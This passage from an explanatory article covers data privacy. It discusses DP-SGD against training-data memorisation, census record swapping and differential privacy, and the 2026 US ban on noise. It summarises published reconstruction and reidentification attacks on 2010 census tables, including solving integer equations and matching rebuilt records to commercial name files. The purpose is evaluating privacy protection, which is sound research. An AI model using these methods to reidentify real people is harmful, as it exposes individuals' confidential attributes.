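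Domingo-Ferrer cites one study in which standard methods against overfitting balanced accuracy and privacy better than DP-SGD, and another in which only DP-SGD stopped a language model from memorising planted sequences. He points out that random planted sequences are outliers, so tests that use them give a pessimistic view of the risk. That is fair for the typical person, but a data holder who promises to protect everyone has to protect the outliers too, and can't confirm that from an average.

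Aerni and colleagues' results show that clipping and noise can be worth using even when a small ε is impractical for the data holder, and that any new heuristic defence needs to be compared with DP-SGD. The results don't show that ε = 1,000 is safe, because DP-SGD's success against membership attacks at that level is itself only a test result.

A holder can also add a heuristic defence to DP-SGD. Modi and colleagues repeatedly use the partly trained model to score the records during training, and remove the most unusual ones. Each record's score depends on the other records only through the privately trained model, so two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering and the proved ε doesn't change. In tests with images planted in the training data, filtering reduced the measured leakage, sometimes almost to zero, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The effect on minority groups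 was mild if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that current audits may be missing some of the leakage. Future attacks may find more, but they can't exceed the limit that DP-SGD guarantees.

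## The US census: swapping, differential privacy and the 2026 ban on noise

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed population counts, and federal law requires it to keep each person's answers confidential. It protected the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses mainly by swapping records, an ad hoc form of masking, and the 2020 census with differential privacy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned both methods for new statistics.

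### Swapping households

The Bureau swapped records by picking households at random and exchanging their locations with those of similar households elsewhere. Suppose the Reyes family, a Hispanic couple with one child, lives on one block, and the Novaks, a White couple with one child, live on another. After a swap, the Bureau's file shows each family on the other's block. Both blocks keep the right number of adults and children, because the Bureau swapped only households that matched on these numbers. But the tables for both blocks contain the wrong ethnicities and ages.

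A household was more likely to be swapped if it had unusual attributes or lived on a block with few people (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*). The Bureau kept the exact rules and rates secret. The usual argument for swapping, as Bailie and colleagues describe it, is that any household might have been swapped, so nobody can be sure that a record shown on a block belongs to someone who lives there.

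The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the swapped file for 2010. Most of its tables covered single blocks, the smallest census areas, and half of all populated blocks had 23 people or fewer. The Bureau assumed that tables reveal less than the records behind them, so it was much stricter about publishing individual records. It released only a 10% sample of these and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

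### Rebuilding the 2010 records

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They were all Bureau employees or contractors at the time, so they could check their results against the confidential answers.

They began with a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident. Three separate tables showed that this person was White, a man aged 25 to 29, and not Hispanic, which together gave his whole record. Larger blocks need a computer, because each published count is a sum over many unknown records. The tables therefore form a set of equations with whole-number unknowns, and standard optimisation software can solve them. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of 16 records fitted the tables.

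Abowd and colleagues did this for the whole country, using 34 of the 180 table sets. One block-level table grouped ages into bands, and another gave single years of age for young people. Together they gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands on every block, so the software only had to work out race and ethnicity.

They then calculated how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. The 70% of populated blocks that had only one solution were home to 97 million people. An attacker can confirm from public data alone that a block has only one solution, and so know that its rebuilt records match the swapped file, with ages grouped into bands. Nationwide, no other solution could differ from theirs in more than 20.1% of records.

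The rebuilt records also matched 91.9% of the original, unswapped answers, or 46.6% when ages had to match exactly. Swapping had changed little overall, as the swapped file matched 96.4% of the original answers, but it matched only 74% on blocks of fewer than ten people.

### Putting names to the records

The rebuilt records have no names. To add them, an attacker needs another file that lists people's names, addresses, sex and dates of birth. For each person in that file, the attacker looks for a rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age, and reads off the race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues tried this with commercial data from around 2010, and with a best-case file for the attacker that took everyone's details from the census itself.

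| | Commercial file | Best-case file |
|---|---|---|
| People in the attacker's file | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| People matched to a rebuilt record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Matches with the right race and ethnicity | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of matches that were right | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Share right when guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% |

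The commercial file did worse largely because only 37% of its records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age band.

The last row of the table is close to the objection that Ruggles and Van Riper raised in 2022. They argued that chance could explain much of the Bureau's success, and other critics made similar comparisons with simple guessing. Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well nationally, but reply that a national average doesn't show how badly it does for people who differ from their neighbours. If nine people on a block are White and the tenth is Asian, guessing "White" for everyone is 90% accurate but wrong about the tenth.

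They therefore looked at 3.4 million people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived on a block with a single solution. Using the best-case file, the attack matched 2.4 million of them and was right about 95.2% of those. Guessing the most common answer was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's mix was right 20.2% of the time. Even with the commercial file, the attack matched 587,000 people in this group and was right about 95.4% of them.

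This answers the objection, because the attack could succeed only by using these people's own records. But swapping did protect about 0.9 million of the 3.4 million, who had no match in the rebuilt file but would have had one in the original. Abowd and colleagues also used the confidential answers to decide who belonged in the group. An outside attacker would have to choose targets from the rebuilt file, which includes households the Bureau moved in from elsewhere, and so might be right less often.

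Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity only as an example. They think a similar attack could reveal facts that may seem more sensitive, such as whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage, whether a child is adopted, or whether a household has more people than its lease allows, but they did not test this.

### When several reconstructions fit

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), Muralidhar objected to an earlier Bureau claim of 179 million re-identifications. He found a "practically infinite number" of reconstructions that fit the tables, each giving the records different identities. The Bureau had used only one. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer developed this criticism in a 2023 paper on why database reconstruction is not so easy.

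The number of solutions matters less than how much they differ, as with Domingo-Ferrer's similar objection to Dinur and Nissim's theorem. Abowd and colleagues measured this difference directly. The objection still applies to the roughly 210 million people on blocks with more than one solution, because an attacker can't be sure which of their rebuilt records are right.

In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to tell which reconstructed records are more likely to be real. Their program starts from a random guess and searches for records that fit the published tables. It repeats the search many times and ranks records by how often they appear, because those that keep reappearing are more likely to be real. Dick and colleagues tested the program on synthetic census records the Bureau had released, and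 compared it with sampling from the known mix of people in the nation, state, county, tract (an area of about 4,000 people) or block. From a random start, the program recovered more records exactly than sampling at any level except the block. It also outperformed block-level sampling when it started from the block-level mix instead of a random guess.

*An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) disputes what this means for real people. In its experiments, the ranking could not guide an attacker to the right identities or reveal people's attributes. Dick and colleagues had treated attaching names as a separate problem and relied on earlier work to argue that the risk was generally high. The Bureau's experiment is better evidence on this point because Abowd and colleagues could check whether the names and answers were correct.

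### How the 2020 system worked

TopDown, the Bureau's differentially private system for 2020, worked in two stages. For the data used to draw voting districts, it first divided people into 2,016 categories by voting age, ethnicity, race and type of housing. It counted them at each level of geography, down to the block, and added Gaussian noise rounded to whole numbers in a way the privacy proof allows for. The second stage, which Kenny and colleagues describe as a long series of optimisation steps, turned the noisy counts into a new set of records. The counts in these records were non-negative whole numbers, and the blocks added up to the tracts and the tracts to the counties.

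The Bureau kept state populations exact, as the Constitution requires, along with the number of housing units on each block and some other statistics. The second stage took these figures from the confidential data, so it wasn't pure post-processing and the usual privacy proof doesn't cover it. Bailie and colleagues proved a guarantee for the whole procedure that accounts for the exact figures.

In June 2021 the Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. More detailed tables released later used additional budget. An ε of 17.14 would allow one person's record to make an output up to 28 million times as likely. Gaussian noise protects people better than this bound suggests, but the protection is still weak against an attacker who knows everyone else's answers and sees all the noisy counts. By the exact Gaussian condition,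 if such an attacker started with even odds between two versions of a person's record, they would pick the right one at most about 88% of the time.

### Errors in small areas

Kenny and colleagues measured how much TopDown reduces accuracy, using its output on the 2010 answers. The true population of each block was public because swapping had left it unchanged. The table compares average errors in block population, including the Bureau's estimates of ordinary census mistakes.

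| Source of error in a block's population | Average size, in people |
|---|---|
| Swapping | 0 |
| TopDown, final figures | 4.9 |
| TopDown, noisy counts before the second stage | 39.1 |
| People missed or wrongly included by the census | 5.5 |
| Other mistakes, such as placing a home on the wrong block | 1.5 |

An error of 4.9 people is large for a typical block of 23. Kenny and colleagues estimate that TopDown increases the variance of the errors in block populations by about 75%. Errors matter much less for tracts and counties, which have far more people.

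Swapping loses its advantage when the tables break the population down by race. The true counts by race are secret, so Kenny and colleagues estimated the errors by comparing the published figures with the noisy counts, which are right on average, and allowing for the known size of the noise. Under either system, the typical error in a block's count of a racial group was about three people, which can be more people than the group contains. Users of the earlier censuses had the same problem but had no published figures from which they could learn of it.

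TopDown's errors also have a pattern. The second stage must adjust any count below zero, which tends to raise the counts for small populations. Kenny and colleagues found that TopDown overcounted small blocks by two or three people on average and undercounted large ones. They compared two independent runs and found that about 40% of the variance in the errors for towns' voting-age populations was systematic, so running the system again would not remove it. TopDown also undercounted voting districts and similar areas that were between 30% and 70% non-White, by one to three people on average.

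*Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) rebuilt a swapping program from public documents and found that swapping and differential privacy can bias a statistic in different directions even when their errors are similar in size. A researcher comparing the 2010 and 2020 censuses could therefore mistake a change of method for a change in the population.

### Drawing voting districts

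Small errors can matter a great deal when the law sets a sharp limit. A district only a few people inside the limit on unequal populations may fall outside it when the noise changes. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), an earlier paper by Kenny and others, found that treating the protected data as exact could change the number of districts in which minority voters form a majority. *Census TopDown* (2022), by Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, found more reassuring results for Texas, where mapmakers using reconstructed data could still draw districts of acceptably equal size and detect racially polarised voting.

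In *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2024) analysed millions of computer-drawn plans for state legislatures. They confirmed that legal thresholds can amplify the noise, but found no support, at least for state legislatures, for Alabama's claim that differential privacy "inhibits a State's right to draw fair lines".

Kenny and colleagues have also argued that people's race is easy to predict under both systems, which raises the question of what the new one protects. The Bureau replies that such predictions mostly come from the neighbourhood's racial makeup. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are White, so anyone can guess a resident's race whether or not that person filled in the census form. As with Gertrude's insurance premium, differential privacy doesn't limit such inferences.

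Abowd and colleagues tested what TopDown does protect by applying it to the 2010 answers and repeating their attack. They also tried two simpler versions of swapping. The last column covers the same exposed group as before and uses the best-case file.

| Protection | Rebuilt records that agree with the original answers | Matched people whose race and ethnicity the attack got right |
|---|---|---|
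| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| TopDown | 36.6% | 21.8% |

With TopDown, the attacker did little better than guessing from the block's mix, which was right 20.2% of the time. Swapping half of all homes left people far more exposed than TopDown did and made most statistics less accurate. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines writes that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data most useful among the options that stopped the attack. But the test covers only one attack, and with such a large ε, the formal limit adds fairly weak assurance about others.

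### Can swapping be differentially private?

Bailie and colleagues proved that a form of swapping satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, provided that the definition compares only datasets with the same fixed totals. Suppose the Bureau swaps the locations of the Reyes and Novak families with probability 5%, which amounts to using randomised response to report where each family lives. The file then has a 95% chance of showing the Reyes family on the first block if they live there, and a 5% chance if they live on the second. The ratio of these probabilities is 19, so ε is ln 19, or about 2.9.

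If swapping exchanges the two families with probability 50%, ε falls to zero, because the file is equally likely to show either arrangement. But the file still lists both families' ethnicities and ages in full, because the guarantee covers only which family lives on which block.

The gap comes from the fixed totals. When the Bureau swaps only within a county, every table for the whole county stays exact. If one person in the county has a rare combination of age and race, the county table will show that person. And if no other household matches the Reyes family in size, the Bureau has nobody to swap them with. Every dataset allowed in the comparison then has a household of that size on the same block, so the guarantee doesn't hide where they live.

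Bailie and colleagues calculate that their form of swapping would have given a smaller ε in 2020 than TopDown, the system actually used, but only by leaving many more statistics exact. They warn against comparing two values of ε without also comparing what each method leaves exact. Their result also doesn't establish a privacy guarantee for the 2010 census, because the procedure used then differed from theirs in ways that are hard to analyse, and some of its details are still secret.

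### The 2026 order

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. It covers all statistical products released by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the country's economic accounts. The order bans "noise infusion", which it defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries. Agencies should instead use coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, broader groups or ranges. They may withhold figures (suppression) only as a last resort.

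The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, updated in August 2026, explains that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau therefore can't return to its 2010 method. The order doesn't affect statistics that are already public. The Bureau may still make new tables from internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more, so some new tables could contain old noise.

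The Department says its priority is to give the public accurate and objective information. The Bureau adds that noise had led to concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. These concerns have some merit because, as the Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) points out, a coarsened figure is true but less detailed, whereas a noisy figure may be wrong. The foundation takes no position on the order. It says that accountable officials can legitimately choose the balance between accuracy and confidentiality, but that how best to achieve that balance is largely a technical question.

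However, a coarsened figure is consistent only with what the census recorded, which may differ from the actual population. On an average block, the ordinary counting errors in the table above are about as large as the errors TopDown adds. Coarsening doesn't correct these counting errors, and the order doesn't require the Bureau to publish their size.

### What coarsening and suppression leave exposed

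Neither method limits what an attacker can learn from a release. Suppose a company rounds its count of employees with diabetes to the nearest ten, and an attacker knows that 54 of Hugo's colleagues have it. The company will publish 60 if Hugo has diabetes and 50 if he doesn't, so the attacker learns whether he has it. Rounding isn't random, so each result is certain in one case and impossible in the other, which makes δ equal to 1.

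Rounding many overlapping counts doesn't solve the problem either. Dinur and Nissim's theorem covers any answers within a distance E of the truth, whether or not the errors are random. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by at most 5, so E = 5. Using broader groups can also fail when tables overlap. The 2010 block-level tables used age bands, and the attack combined two sets of bands into a finer one.

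Suppression has a similar weakness. Suppose a county has 60 residents over age 90, and its three towns have 41, 16 and 3. The agency withholds the 3 because it is small, but anyone can recover it by subtracting 41 and 16 from 60. To prevent this, the agency has to withhold a second town's figure. Statisticians call this complementary suppression. An agency that publishes thousands of overlapping tables has to check every combination of sums that could reveal a hidden number. Withholding a figure can also reveal that it is below the agency's threshold.

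Both methods can protect people if the agency publishes little enough. To estimate how much data would be lost, Abowd and colleagues applied the 1980 census's suppression rules to the 2010 redistricting tables. The rules would have blanked up to 83.8% of the cells and removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables, leaving too little for mapmakers to draw new districts. Even then, the rules gave no provable defence against rebuilding the records of people who stand out, because they included no complementary suppression.

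### Objections and what comes next

The confidentiality law still applies, so the agencies have to meet it with fewer tools. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data, or both. It is most concerned about rural areas, tribal areas and neighbourhoods. In Kansas, for example, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be hard to publish safely. It says some critics of the 2020 system also oppose the order.

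Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* cites a Bureau simulation of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of employment statistics. In the simulation, the Bureau could release only 10% of the data it now publishes in that set if it didn't add noise. The university centre, which studies children's health coverage, also objects that the Department issued the order without asking for public comment. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the Department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

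In July, the Data Foundation reported that the Department had said the order would not end any statistical product. By August, according to APDU, the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's main yearly household survey, had been delayed indefinitely. The Bureau plans to use only permitted methods for that survey by 2029.

Other changes to the 2030 census are under review. Writing in *Counted* in October, Hardy (2026) listed proposals to add a citizenship question, classify noncitizens as nonresidents and roll back standards for collecting data on race and ethnicity. The public comment period was due to close on 13 October.

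The Bureau plans to release a demonstration of its new 2030 census methods in mid-2027 and ask for feedback. If the release includes block-level tables, outside researchers can count the blocks that have only one possible reconstruction, because that calculation needs no confidential data.
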